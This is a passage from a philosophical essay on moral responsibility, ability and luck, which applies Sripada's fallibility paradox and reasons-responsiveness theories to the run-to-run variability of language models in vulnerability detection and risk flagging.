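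But a random process inside an agent can affect what the agent does without making the result the agent's own. Shabo imagines that scientists have secretly put a second device, the Mini-randomizer, in Clara's brain. When it switches on, it scrambles the signals involved in her deliberation and makes each of her options equally likely, whatever she was inclined to do. Few people would say her choice was then up to her.

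Ordinary sampling, at a temperature of 1, differs from Shabo's Mini-randomizer because it follows the model's probabilities. Higher temperatures make it more like the Mini-randomizer. In Hydari and Iqbal's four-token example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the chance of the least likely token from 1.9 to 7.9 per cent, and at very high temperatures all four would be almost equally likely. We therefore have more reason to treat extra misses at such settings as interference, for which the person who chose the temperature should answer.

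At ordinary settings, counting the draw as part of the system is more natural. A miss is then a failure of the system's own ability, like the small misfire in the nerves that may have spoiled Austin's putt, and no outside obstacle excuses it. But this brings back the luck objection. The system started the fourth and fifth runs in the same condition, apart from a number that has nothing to do with medicine. If the three misses show a fault in the system, that fault is the 30 per cent chance of missing, which was also present in the seven runs that gave the warning.

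## Four errors in a thousand trials

The pharmacist's model both gives and misses warnings without any change in its condition. In *The Fallibility Paradox*, Sripada (2019) imagines a person in a similar position. Fei does one short task a thousand times, tries equally hard throughout, and makes a few mistakes. Unlike van Inwagen's Alice, who had a motive for lying, Fei has no motive for her mistakes, because each one costs an animal charity money that she wants it to have.

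She is doing the Stroop task, which psychologists have used since the 1930s. A screen shows the name of a colour, and she has to say what colour the letters are. This is easy when the word "green" appears in green letters. When the word "red" appears in green letters, the right answer is still "green", but adults read so automatically that "red" tends to come to mind first. Psychologists call these trials incongruent.

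Each correct answer adds 20 cents to a donation to the charity, and each error takes 20 cents away. Fei gets 996 answers right and four wrong, so the charity receives $198.40 instead of $200.

Fei is imaginary, but Sripada cites research in which real people get roughly 5 to 10 per cent of incongruent trials wrong. At that rate, a thousand incongruent trials would produce 50 to 100 errors, so Fei is exceptionally accurate. Rewards for accuracy reduce the error rate, but virtually nobody gets through a long experiment without an error, whatever the reward. Very large rewards can make people do worse, because they choke under pressure.

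### The argument

Many philosophers hold that people are responsible for an action only if the process behind it is *reasons-responsive*, meaning that it would respond to reasons across a suitable range of situations. They often call this process the mechanism. Ordinary deliberation is one example. To find out whether a mechanism is reasons-responsive, we ask what it would do in other situations where there were good reasons to act differently. Sripada argues that this gives the wrong result for Fei:

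- The trials are nearly identical and Fei tries equally hard on all of them, so the same mechanism produces every answer.
- That mechanism is reasons-responsive, since it almost always gives the answer she has reason to give.
- If a reasons-responsive mechanism produces what someone does, and she meets the other conditions for responsibility, then she is responsible for it.
- So Fei is responsible for all 1,000 answers, including the four errors.

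Sripada finds this conclusion highly counterintuitive, because Fei is "powerless to prevent" rare errors. He objects that reasons-responsiveness theories blame people for slips that don't deserve blame, whereas critics have more often complained that these theories excuse slips that do.

The third step mentions other conditions because most of these philosophers think responsibility requires more than reasons-responsiveness. It may also require knowledge, for example, and Sripada assumes that Fei has the knowledge she needs. She knows the rule and can see the letters. Someone could still deny that she knows enough, since she presumably doesn't realise, as she starts to say "red", that it is the wrong answer. But if failing to notice the mistake at that instant excused her, it would also excuse many careless people.

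### How responsive is responsive enough?

Sripada mainly has in mind the answer that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They reject two simpler standards. Strong responsiveness, which they consider too strict, would require that whenever there was sufficient reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it. Weak responsiveness, which they consider too lenient, would require this in only one possible situation.

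The strict standard would excuse Fei, since she had sufficient reason to say "green" and said "red", but it would also excuse far too many other people. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, describe Thomas, who promised to meet a friend at the airport but stayed at home to watch a favourite film, even though he knew he should go. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible for it.

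Fischer and Ravizza settle on *moderate* responsiveness, which has separate standards for recognising reasons and for acting on them. The person must recognise reasons in a pattern that an observer could understand. If Eric thinks $1,000 is too much for a Super Bowl ticket but sees no objection to paying $1,001 or $2,000, he hasn't grasped why the price matters. The standard for acting on reasons is much lower. In at least one possible situation, the same mechanism must lead the person to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

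Others think that one situation is too few. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) reports that Alfred Mele raised this objection to *Responsibility and Control*. Michael McKenna has suggested requiring more than one situation. In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, Brink and Nelkin (2013) treat the capacity to recognise reasons and the capacity to act on them as equally important. Sripada lists Brink and Nelkin among those who set a higher threshold for acting on reasons.

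Raising the threshold does not help with Fei, who gives the right answer 99.6 per cent of the time, and it can make the results stranger. If we required 95 per cent, Fei would be responsible for her four errors, while an ordinary participant who got 92 per cent right would not be responsible for his 80. A threshold above 99.6 per cent would excuse Fei, but few people act on good reasons that reliably, so hardly anyone would be responsible for anything.

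### Each error and all of them

Sripada compares the case with the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961. Suppose a lottery has a thousand tickets and exactly one will win. It seems reasonable to believe that ticket 1 will lose, since its chance of losing is 99.9 per cent, and just as reasonable to believe the same of every other ticket. Together these beliefs imply that every ticket will lose, which is false. Kyburg solved the paradox by denying that reasonable beliefs can always be combined into a larger reasonable belief.

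A defender of reasons-responsiveness might try the same solution. Fei had enough control over each answer to be responsible for it, but it doesn't follow that she had enough control to get all 1,000 right. This seems correct, and the arithmetic supports it. If her chance of an error is 0.4 per cent on every trial and the trials are independent, then:

chance of a perfect run = (1 − 0.004)^1000 = 0.996^1000 ≈ 0.018

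This is about 1.8 per cent, or one run in 55. According to Jaster's success view, which bases ability on how often someone succeeds, Fei can therefore have the ability to get any given trial right but not the ability to get them all right.

Sripada's argument applies the theory to each of the four errors separately, and each time the theory implies that she is responsible. Those four results don't change even if control over each answer doesn't add up to control over all of them.

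A perfect run is unlikely for Fei but not impossible, so "powerless" is slightly too strong. The word would be more accurate for 10,000 trials, where her chance of a perfect run would be about four in a billion billion. The 1.8 per cent figure also assumes that errors on different trials are independent. Suppose that in half of her sessions she is so alert that she makes no errors, and in the other half her error rate is 0.8 per cent. Her average rate is still 0.4 per cent, but her chance of a perfect run is about 50 per cent.

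A more serious difficulty is that the theory implies Fei is responsible for four *particular* errors, and none of those was inevitable. She almost certainly could not have avoided making *some* errors, but just before each one she had a 99.6 per cent chance of answering correctly. Similarly, the ticket that won Kyburg's lottery was not bound to win, although some ticket was. So we can't excuse her for an error on trial 412, say, just because she was almost certain to make an error somewhere.

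Two variations on the case suggest that inevitability isn't what excuses Fei. In one, she does a single trial and gets it wrong. Her error wasn't inevitable, since she had a 99.6 per cent chance of getting the trial right, yet blaming her seems no fairer than before.

In the other, Alice has a thousand opportunities to gain something by lying, and each time she has a 0.4 per cent chance of giving in. She tells four lies. Her chance of never lying was also 1.8 per cent, but nobody would excuse her lies on the grounds that a few were to be expected.

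I think the paradox survives in a simpler form. It needs only one trial on which Fei tries her best, has a highly reliable mechanism, and gets the answer wrong. The theory still implies that she is responsible, which seems wrong. The thousand trials are useful mainly because they show that her mechanism is reliable. Her failure rate can't be what makes her blameless, because Alice has the same failure rate and is to blame.

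### A different mechanism on the bad trials

A defender of the theory can deny that the same mechanism produced all the answers. If a different mechanism produced the four wrong ones, and it was not reasons-responsive, then Fei is not responsible for them. Fischer and Ravizza allow this reply because they say very little about how to tell one mechanism from another.

Sripada answers with psychologists' models of the Stroop task. Reading the word is a strong habit, and naming the colour of the letters is a weaker response that needs support from attention. In one family of models, the decision is like a random walk between two boundaries, one for each answer. Attention pulls the walk towards the right answer, while noise in the nervous system pushes it one way or the other from moment to moment. The person gives whichever answer the walk reaches first. In the simplest version:

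chance of an error = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2va / s²))

Here v is the strength of the pull, a is the distance from the starting point to each boundary, and s is the size of the noise. Fei's error rate of 0.4 per cent corresponds to a value of about 5.5 for 2va / s². If she could double that value, she would make an error about once in 62,000 trials, but no finite value would reduce the chance to zero. (The Stroop task requires a more elaborate version, but Sripada notes that the basic picture is the same.)

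If these models are roughly right, good and bad trials involve the same mechanism and the same amount of attention, and only the noise differs. If we counted the exact noise as part of the mechanism, a different mechanism would operate on each trial, but Fei's successes would then be fixed too, and she would get no credit for the 996 answers she got right. Excusing a model's miss because of its seed has the same drawback.

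Fei may not have been doing her best, because in these models moving the boundaries further apart makes errors rarer but answers slower. To say that she was, we have to assume that the task has a time limit, or that she was already as careful as the task allowed.

One could also separate the mechanisms by whether the answer fits Fei's goals and her concern for animals. These helped to produce the answer on 996 trials, and the answer went against them on the other four. Sripada replies that anyone who draws the line there has given up the original theory, because Fei's responsibility would then depend on whether the answer expressed what she values, and no longer on how the mechanism would behave in other situations.

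Brink and Nelkin, among others, ask whether the agent, rather than a mechanism inside her, is reasons-responsive. Sripada argues that this makes little difference. This seems right, since Fei as a whole person responds to reasons at least as well as any part of her does. But Brink and Nelkin also hold that blame presupposes a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing, which depends on the situation as well as on the person's capacities. This would excuse Fei for not getting a perfect score, because she had only a 1.8 per cent chance of getting one, which is not a fair opportunity. It gives her much less of an excuse for a single error, because she had a 99.6 per cent chance of getting that trial right, which is about as good an opportunity as people ever have.

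### Responsible, but only slightly?

Perhaps Fei is responsible for her errors, but too slightly for blame to be appropriate. We can check this with Coates and Swenson's way of measuring degrees of responsibility.

Coates and Swenson compare Thomas with Marcia, who also broke a promise to meet a friend at the airport. Marcia was depressed and had trouble getting off the couch. She meets the minimum standard for acting on reasons, because she would have left her apartment if it had been on fire or if someone had offered her a million dollars. But it would have taken something that drastic, while a duller film might have been enough to get Thomas to the airport. Coates and Swenson conclude that Thomas is more responsible. In their view, a person is more responsible the more closely the actual situation resembles the nearest one in which the same mechanism responds correctly.

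By this measure, Fei is about as responsible as anyone could be, because the nearest situation in which she answers correctly differs from the actual one only by a little noise in her nervous system. For Thomas not to abandon his friend, his mood or the television schedule would have had to be different. So the measure makes Fei at least as responsible for saying "red" as Thomas is for abandoning his friend, but this defence works only if she is less responsible.

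Coates and Swenson also think that people are less responsible if they are less able to recognise the relevant reasons. For example, a 14-year-old who robs a shop is less responsible than a 37-year-old who does the same. This doesn't help either, because Fei recognises all the relevant reasons.

The low stakes don't explain why Fei deserves little blame. Each error costs the charity only 40 cents (the 20 cents it loses plus the 20 it would have gained), which makes her errors easy to shrug off. But if each error led to the death of a dog, Fei would be distraught, and we would still not think her much to blame.

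### What the error says about her

Sripada has a different kind of theory, which he calls valuationist. Under valuationist theories, people are responsible for actions that express what they value or care about. In his version, an action expresses a value only if that value helps to motivate it. None of Fei's values motivated her to say "red", so she is not responsible for it. Alice's lies came from her wish to gain something, so she is responsible for them. The theory therefore distinguishes Fei from Alice, which their failure rates can't do.

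It has more trouble with forgetfulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* discusses a case by Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas. Randy promises Al that he will buy bourbon on his way to work. He starts thinking about a paper he is writing, drives past the shop, and remembers the bourbon only when he arrives. Nothing he values motivated him to forget it. Yet he seems to owe Al an apology, which suggests he is responsible.

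Reasons-responsiveness theories can explain this. The entry describes a model in which people attend to the thought their brain currently rates as most valuable. These ratings usually track a person's goals, so the process behind them is plausibly reasons-responsive, and Randy is responsible for forgetting. The difficulty is that the same reasoning makes Fei responsible for her errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a way to excuse Randy. No brain can rate every thought correctly, so if his failed to rate the bourbon higher as he approached the shop, he may have acted in ignorance.

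A valuationist could accept that excuse or say that someone who cared more about his promise would have remembered it. Neither answer seems right for every case of forgetting. Sripada acknowledges that a complete defence of his view would have to answer Murray and colleagues, who argue that people are responsible for some slips, but he does not attempt such a defence.

Randy could easily have put a note on the dashboard. As the case is set up, Fei could have done nothing more except refuse to take part, and then the charity would have lost $198.40. This difference may matter more than the difference in their values. If Randy had tried several kinds of reminder and all of them had failed, his case would look much more like Fei's.

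### Did she have to be able to do otherwise?

If Austin was right that people can fail at something they are able to do, Fei could have answered correctly on each of the four trials. So if she isn't responsible for her errors, it can't be because she was unable to avoid them. This affects an old argument about free will.

According to the Principle of Alternative Possibilities, people are responsible for something they did only if they could have done otherwise. Storrs-Fox observes that philosophers often support the principle with cases like Carl Ginet's, in which a drug slows a driver's reactions so much that she can't avoid a pedestrian. She doesn't seem responsible for hitting him, and the obvious explanation is that she couldn't have done otherwise.

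Storrs-Fox adapted Krishani's case from Ginet's by making the drug weaker. Krishani could have avoided the pedestrian but still doesn't seem responsible for hitting him, so something other than inability excuses her. The same excuse is present in Ginet's case, where the drug also caused the collision, so it can explain why his driver isn't responsible without the principle. The argument also applies to praise. A jogger who trips and knocks over an escaping thief deserves no credit, even if he had a good chance of keeping his balance.

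A supporter of the principle might say that Krishani did become unable to avoid the pedestrian at the last moment, once her brain had started on one of the slow sequences. Likewise, Fei could not get the right answer once the noise had carried her to the wrong one. But Storrs-Fox points out that this is true of nearly every action. Ten milliseconds before Laura's fist reaches Al, it is too late for her to stop the punch, and she is still responsible for it. The supporter would have to explain why being unable to stop at the last moment excuses Krishani but not Laura.

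Storrs-Fox uses a distinction from the linguist Rajesh Bhatt to explain why it is so natural to say that Krishani "was unable to avoid" the pedestrian. "John was able to sit through the opera" can mean that he managed to, or only that he had the ability, in which case he may have walked out halfway through. Krishani was unable to avoid the pedestrian in the sense that she didn't manage to. Fei was unable to avoid her four errors in the same sense, but that means only that she made them.

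Storrs-Fox does not claim to have refuted the principle. Someone could still hold that Ginet's driver has two excuses, the drug's influence and her inability. Someone who denies that Austin could have holed his putt will also deny that Krishani could have avoided the pedestrian. The principle has other defences, such as the argument that people can't have a duty to do what they are unable to do. But anyone who keeps the principle by requiring an *infallible* ability to do otherwise would have to accept that people are hardly ever responsible for anything.

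Fei's case strengthens this argument in one respect, because her errors involved no drug and came from the ordinary working of a healthy brain. But her case is also less clear. People who think a drug excuses Krishani may not agree that ordinary noise excuses Fei.

### Four hundred errors and little effort

Suppose Theo does the same thousand trials while watching football on his phone. He gets 600 right and 400 wrong, so the charity receives $40.

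The near certainty of making some errors doesn't excuse them. If it did, Theo would have a far better excuse than Fei, since at a 40 per cent error rate his chance of a perfect run is about one in 10 to the power of 222. Yet he is clearly more open to blame, because most of his errors are due to a lack of effort and hers are not. Suppose he would have made only 50 errors if he had paid attention. Then his lack of effort caused 350 of the 400, which cost the charity $140. We can't tell which 350 they are, but we can blame him for not paying attention and for the cost of it without deciding whether he would have got trial 412 right.

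A reasons-responsiveness theory with a high threshold, such as acting on reasons 80 per cent of the time, appears to excuse Theo because he falls short of it. Coates and Swenson suggest a way to avoid this awkward result. They argue that people who have dulled their own sensitivity to reasons through earlier choices are not much less responsible for what follows. Theo chose to watch football, and he could respond to reasons perfectly well when he made that choice.

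Theo's high error rate matters less than his poor effort. Nora, who is recovering from a head injury, also makes 400 errors, but she concentrates as hard as Fei does. She earns the charity the same $40 as Theo, and nobody would blame her for the rest. If she knew about her error rate and took a job that required reading warning lights, we could blame her for taking the job, though not for misreading a particular light while doing her best.

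It is hard to say whether a language model that missed 40 per cent of dangerous drug pairs would be more like Theo or more like Nora. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a program that plays the video game Space Invaders. The program adjusts its actions to the circumstances to pursue a goal, so it arguably has the kind of control that responsibility requires. But it would be very odd to praise it for saving the Earth. It may lack, among other things, a sense of right and wrong and a rich set of things it cares about.

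If a language model also lacks these, it can't have Fei's excuse, that her errors went against what she cared about, or Theo's fault, that he cared too little. Altehenger and colleagues would disagree about the fault, since they think the conduct of some AI systems can express a lack of good will. Either way, a pharmacist who knew about the 40 per cent and didn't bother to lower it would be much like Theo.

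## A software flaw found in a few runs out of a hundred

Fei got 996 answers out of a thousand right, and the question was how to interpret her few errors. With some AI systems, it is the successes that are rare. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes giving OpenAI's model o3 the same computer code a hundred times. The code contained a security flaw that Heelan had already found by hand, and o3 found it in eight runs.

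The code shares files over a network and is part of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The flaw was a "use-after-free", in which a program releases a piece of memory but may go on using it. Heelan thought it fairly difficult to spot, though he could have explained it to a colleague in ten minutes. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, or 27,000 tokens, which included everything it needed. He asked the model to look for use-after-free flaws and strongly urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm.

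In 66 runs o3 concluded that the code had no bug, and another 28 reports were false alarms. The three figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs contained more than one report. Two older Anthropic models did worse on the same code. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, or 100,000 tokens, and again ran it a hundred times. It found the flaw in only one run. But the other runs produced a report of a similar flaw he had not known about, which turned out to be real. He put the ratio of good reports to bad ones at about 1 to 50.

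### What a hundred runs can tell us

Eight hits in a hundred runs suggest a true rate of about 8 per cent, but other rates could have given the same count. If the true rate were 4 per cent, o3 would find the flaw eight or more times in about 5 per cent of hundred-run experiments. If the true rate were 15 per cent, o3 would find it eight times or fewer in about 3 per cent of them. So the result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 4 to 15 per cent.

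A model that never finds the flaw in a hundred runs may still be able to find it. If its true rate of finding the flaw is p, the chance of no hits in a hundred runs is (1 − p)^100. That chance is about 5 per cent when p is 3 per cent, so Sonnet 3.5's result is compatible with any rate up to about 3 per cent. When p is 1 per cent, the chance is 37 per cent.

Heelan describes o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7 on this test. The counts of eight and three fit that but are only weak evidence for it. If the two models were equally good, eleven hits would split at least as unevenly as eight to three about one time in five. The drop from eight hits to one with the longer code is stronger evidence of a real difference, since chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about one time in thirty.

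The true rate also determines how many runs someone needs. Rearranging the first section's formula gives the number of independent runs, n, for a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

At a failure rate of 8 per cent, n is 35.9, so 36 runs are enough. But the rate could be anywhere from 4 per cent, which would require 74 runs, to 15 per cent, which would require 19.

Most tests use far fewer runs than Heelan's, and their results look more certain than they are. A model that finds a flaw in three runs out of three could have a true rate as low as 37 per cent, because at that rate it would still succeed in all three about 5 per cent of the time (0.37^3 ≈ 0.05). By the same calculation, a model that finds the flaw in eight runs out of eight could have a true rate as low as about 69 per cent.

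### Flags on safe code

A hit rate means little unless we also know how often the system flags code that has no flaw. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 files have a flaw, and a system flags 30 per cent of the flawed files and 30 per cent of the others. It flags 30 files with a flaw and 270 without one. One in ten flagged files has a flaw, the same proportion as among all the files, so the 30 hits don't show that the system can detect flaws.

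Running the system repeatedly makes it look better but no more useful, because over ten runs it will flag about 97 per cent of both the flawed files and the safe ones at least once. A system detects flaws only if its hit rate is higher than its false alarm rate, and the gap between them measures how well it discriminates. Even a system that discriminates will raise more false alarms when run repeatedly. If it flags a flaw in 8 per cent of runs on flawed code and 1 per cent of runs on safe code, 36 runs give a 95 per cent chance of at least one correct flag and a 30 per cent chance of at least one false one.

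Heelan counted a run as a hit only if it reported the flaw he had in mind. If he had counted any report of a bug, o3 would have scored about 34. A random guess is unlikely to identify the right place and cause in 3,300 lines of code. But o3 might have been reporting the same flaw wherever code released memory in a certain way, whether or not doing so was safe. To test this, one could repair the flaw and run o3 again.

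That check would have been harder than it sounds, because the repair Heelan had proposed for the original flaw was not sufficient. He realised this while reading o3's report of the unknown flaw. Some of o3's earlier reports contained the same mistake, but others identified the problem. If he had used his repaired version as an example of safe code, he would have counted some correct warnings as false alarms.

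Fort ran the comparison in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, giving six fairly small models a function with a known flaw from FreeBSD, another operating system, and the repaired function, three times each. All six flagged the flawed version every time. On the repaired version, GPT-OSS-120b raised no false alarms, Qwen3 32B raised one, Codestral raised two, and the other three models raised one every time. Those three would have had perfect scores on a test with only the flawed code, although their flags didn't distinguish it from the repaired code. Fort notes that the prompt probably encouraged the models to look for flaws.

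A system can reduce its false alarms by checking its own reports. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a scanner that reviews each finding several times before reporting it. With this scanner, GPT-OSS-20b went from three false alarms in three runs on the repaired code to none, but it found the flaw in only two runs out of three. Qwen3 32B found the flaw in one run and raised a false alarm in one run, so its results give no sign that it could tell flawed code from repaired code. The extra checks may not explain all the lost detections, since the models now had to read a whole file of 1,653 lines. Fort's company, AISLE, sells this kind of analysis and has an interest in showing that cheap models can do it, but the false alarms do not serve that interest.

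Larger models raise false alarms too. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports false alarm rates between 15 and 46 per cent for leading general-purpose models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 68.7 per cent of all samples vulnerable. The paper argues for a specialised model, whose false alarm rate was 9.7 per cent.

### How 2026 models do

The best models of late 2026 found most of the flaws in one demanding test. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 real changes that had introduced flaws into programs such as the Firefox browser. Eight models reviewed each change, with access to the rest of the program's code but no hint about the flaw. Each model found between 32.5 and 78.1 per cent of the flaws, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol found the most.

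A model got credit only if it explained what caused the flaw. In 68 per cent of the misses, the model had reported something in a file that contained the flaw but had given the wrong explanation. A test that gave credit just for flagging the right file would have counted all of these as hits.

Yang and colleagues also made a repaired version of each change. They found that models often write nearly identical reports on the flawed and repaired versions, naming the same function and the same type of error. Such a report may be correct about the flawed version, but it is poor evidence that the model noticed the flaw, because the model may only have recognised a kind of code that often has one. The percentages above count hits on the flawed versions and are not adjusted for this.

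Those percentages also differ in meaning from Heelan's 8 per cent. Each is the share of 265 changes in which a model found the flaw, with one verdict per change, so it doesn't show how often the model would find the same flaw again. Almost every model found at least 90 per cent of the flaws that nearly all the others found. Of the flaws that few others found, the top four models found about half and the rest at most a fifth. All eight missed the same 23 flaws.

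Results are much lower on the Linux kernel, where Heelan's flaw was. Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues (2026), in *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection*, tested four models on 100 kernel flaws. Each model worked through every flaw with 37 different sets of written instructions, for a total of 14,800 runs. The models named the right function in 24.4 per cent of runs, but also named the faulty statement and the type of flaw in only 11.1 per cent. Part of the gap probably comes from the models, which included the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the year-old DeepSeek-V3.2. Part may come from the task, because Yang and colleagues showed each model the change that had introduced the flaw.

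The amount of code the model is given also matters. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), GPT-5.4 looked for the same FreeBSD flaw that Fort used. It identified the right function and part of the cause in two of eight runs when given the whole file, and in all eight when given only the function. Semgrep sells tools that pick out suspicious code for a model to examine, so this result suits its business, but it agrees with what Heelan saw when he gave o3 longer input.

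### Any run or every run

Succeeding at least once in k runs (pass@k) is different from succeeding in all k runs, as described in the first section. At a rate of 8 per cent, o3 has a 95 per cent chance of finding the flaw at least once in 36 runs, but only a 0.64 per cent chance of finding it in both of two runs.

Pass@k suits someone who can run the system many times and recognise a success when it appears. Heelan can do this, and he told a reader that if you can check the results, it doesn't matter if 99 per cent of the output is nonsense. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe about a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD, one of which found a 27-year-old flaw. They write that "we can't know in advance which run will succeed". (These runs concentrated on different files, so one in a thousand is not the model's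 success rate on the file with the flaw.) They had a tool that reliably separates real memory-handling flaws from imaginary ones. Success in every run matters more to people who have no such tool and rely on each answer.

The two measures can differ widely. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran the same scan ten times on Pillow, a library for handling images. Each run reported a similar number of possible flaws, between 125 and 147. But the ten runs together reported 243 different places in the code, and only 56 of those appeared in every run. On average, three runs together covered about 76 per cent of the 243 places, and five covered about 86 per cent. Not all of the reports were correct, so covering more of them does not mean finding proportionally more real flaws.

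Real flaws show a similar pattern. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on 95 flaws that an AI system had first discovered, and found that each model caught roughly 12 to 20 more of them in four runs than in one. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by a company that sells a competing kind of scanner, nearly half of the reports made only by language models appeared in just one of five identical scans. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that no model gave fully consistent results even over three runs, though Gemini came close.

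Some researchers use pass@k to find the limit of what a model can do at all. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts a problem as within a model's potential if any of k runs solves it. The paper uses this measure to study a common form of training in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. Many people believed that this training gives models new reasoning abilities.

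The trained models did better than the original ones when each had a single run, but with many runs the original models overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a large original model solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version when each had 128 runs per problem. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

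Suppose, for example, that a model solves each of 100 problems 5 per cent of the time. Training raises the rate to 90 per cent on 80 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 20. With one run per problem, the model goes from about 5 correct answers to about 72. With 128 runs per problem, it goes from solving nearly all 100 at least once to solving 80.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) holds instead that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can extend a model's capacity beyond that of the original if it follows a curriculum, usually a sequence from easier problems to harder ones. Yue and colleagues had not ruled this out, since their claim was about the methods then in use. They had also found that a model can gain new reasoning by learning from a stronger model's answers.

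Measurements alone may not settle the dispute, because the answer depends on k, the number of runs. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in 10,000 to one in two. With 1,000 runs, the original model will probably fail every time, so training will appear to have created a new capacity. With 100,000 runs, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, so training will appear not to have created one.

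Yue and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, admitting that with an astronomically large k, even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually produce the correct reasoning. They reply that the original models succeed within 128 or 1,024 runs, which is affordable. This excludes the random program, but it makes the limit of a model's capacity depend on how much computing the researchers can pay for.

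Reading the reasoning is a better safeguard against luck. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had solved 25 with a success rate below 5 per cent. For 24 of them, at least one run had reached the answer by valid reasoning. So a low success rate need not mean that the successes are guesses. Whether the successes were guesses is also the question about o3's eight hits.

### When a model "tries"

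In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM. Like Schwarz's random translator, it ignores its input and picks every token with equal probability, so by chance it could produce even a perfect description of Heelan's flaw. They think very few claims about what UNIFORM is able to do are true. They accept that a model that has just done something was in some sense able to do it (the sense at issue with lucky bull's-eyes), but they don't think this is the sense that matters when we evaluate models.

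Their own account is a version of the conditional analysis that Austin attacked. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They illustrate the conditions behind this account with the example of Kevin, who claims he can tell Ming vases from forgeries.

One condition is reliability. Kevin may judge a single vase correctly by luck, so we need to see him judge many. The reliability required depends on the capability. Harding and Sharadin note that when a capability is harmful, such as producing hate speech, it may be a concern if a model does it in even one situation.

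Another condition is that competence must be distinct from performance. Kevin may fail because the room is dark or something distracts him, but he still has his skill. Likewise, a model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another. For example, when Xue and colleagues revised five sets of instructions based on earlier failures, the rate of fully correct answers on new flaws rose from 6.05 to 11.20 per cent, although the models had not changed.

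Success must also not be a coincidence. Kevin might have memorised the right answers for these particular vases, or he might be sorting them by wear, which happens to match their age. Harding and Sharadin use "trying" to exclude such cases. In their sense, a model is trying to do something if that aim best explains its output. They don't assume that the model has intentions. To test whether a model is trying, they suggest changing the input. The output should change if the difference matters to the task and stay the same if it doesn't.

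Suppose we tell a model to output 57 whatever the question, then ask it for the sum of 23 and 34. It outputs 57, which is correct. But it still outputs 57 if we replace 23 with 24, so it was not trying to add. UNIFORM fails for the opposite reason, because its output changes even if we only reword the question.

To evaluate a model, Harding and Sharadin would give it many different inputs under several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts and sampling settings. They would discard the outputs in which it wasn't trying. If it reliably succeeds in the rest under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

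Their test for trying assumes that a model gives the same output when nothing relevant has changed, but o3 gave different verdicts on identical code. To apply the test to o3, we would have to compare how often it reports the flaw, because a single answer could change by chance. If o3 was trying to find flaws, it should report this one in far fewer than 8 runs out of a hundred after the flaw is repaired, and in about 8 if we only rename the variables.

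It is also unclear which runs to discard. If o3 wasn't trying in the 66 runs where it reported no bug, it found the flaw in 8 of the other 34, or 24 per cent. If the false alarms are also discarded as attempts to do something else, only the eight hits are left and the success rate is 100 per cent, as it would be for any model that found the flaw even once. It seems more reasonable to count every run as an attempt, because the prompt asked o3 to look for a bug and "no bug" is a normal result of looking. Some of those answers may also reflect the instruction to avoid false alarms. A prompt that was less strict about them might have produced more hits, but also more false alarms.

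On that reading, o3's success rate was 8 per cent, which is not reliable by any ordinary standard. But the account requires only that o3 would be reliable under *some* background conditions, and we could choose these to fit the case. Harding and Sharadin count the random seed as a background condition, so we could reuse the seed from one of the eight successful runs, and o3 would then find the flaw every time if the rest of the computation stayed the same. They also require success on many different inputs, which rules out this trick because that seed would not help with other code.

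Giving o3 less code at a time is a more serious proposal. Heelan's and Semgrep's results both suggest that it would help. If o3 could reliably find such flaws in single functions, it had a capability it mostly failed to show in 3,300 lines. But somebody has to choose the function, and choosing the right one is a large part of finding the flaw. A system that checked every function in turn would avoid this objection, provided it didn't raise false alarms on most of the safe ones.

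If some fair set of conditions would have made o3 reliable, its 92 misses were failures of performance, and we could call them lapses. If no such conditions exist, o3 lacked the capability on Harding and Sharadin's account, and we would have to call its eight hits luck. Even so, they differ from UNIFORM's luck, because o3 seems to have been responding, though only occasionally, to what was wrong with the code. With the longer input, it also described a real flaw that Heelan had never heard of and that it is unlikely to have memorised.

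## Chatbots asked about suicide risk

A model can miss a danger because its answers to the same input vary by chance, as in Heelan's hundred runs, or because some inputs are hard for it, as with Yang and colleagues' 265 changes. An average hit rate doesn't separate these two causes. The difference matters when someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, because that person may ask only once.

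### Two systems that both score 80 per cent

Suppose two systems review the same ten messages, all from people at risk of suicide. System A flags the risk in 80 per cent of its runs on every message. System B always flags it in eight of the messages and never in the other two. If we run each system five times per message and count any flag as a success, the results are very different:

- System A: 1 − 0.2^5 = 0.99968, or about 99.97 per cent
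- System B: still 8 messages out of 10, or 80 per cent

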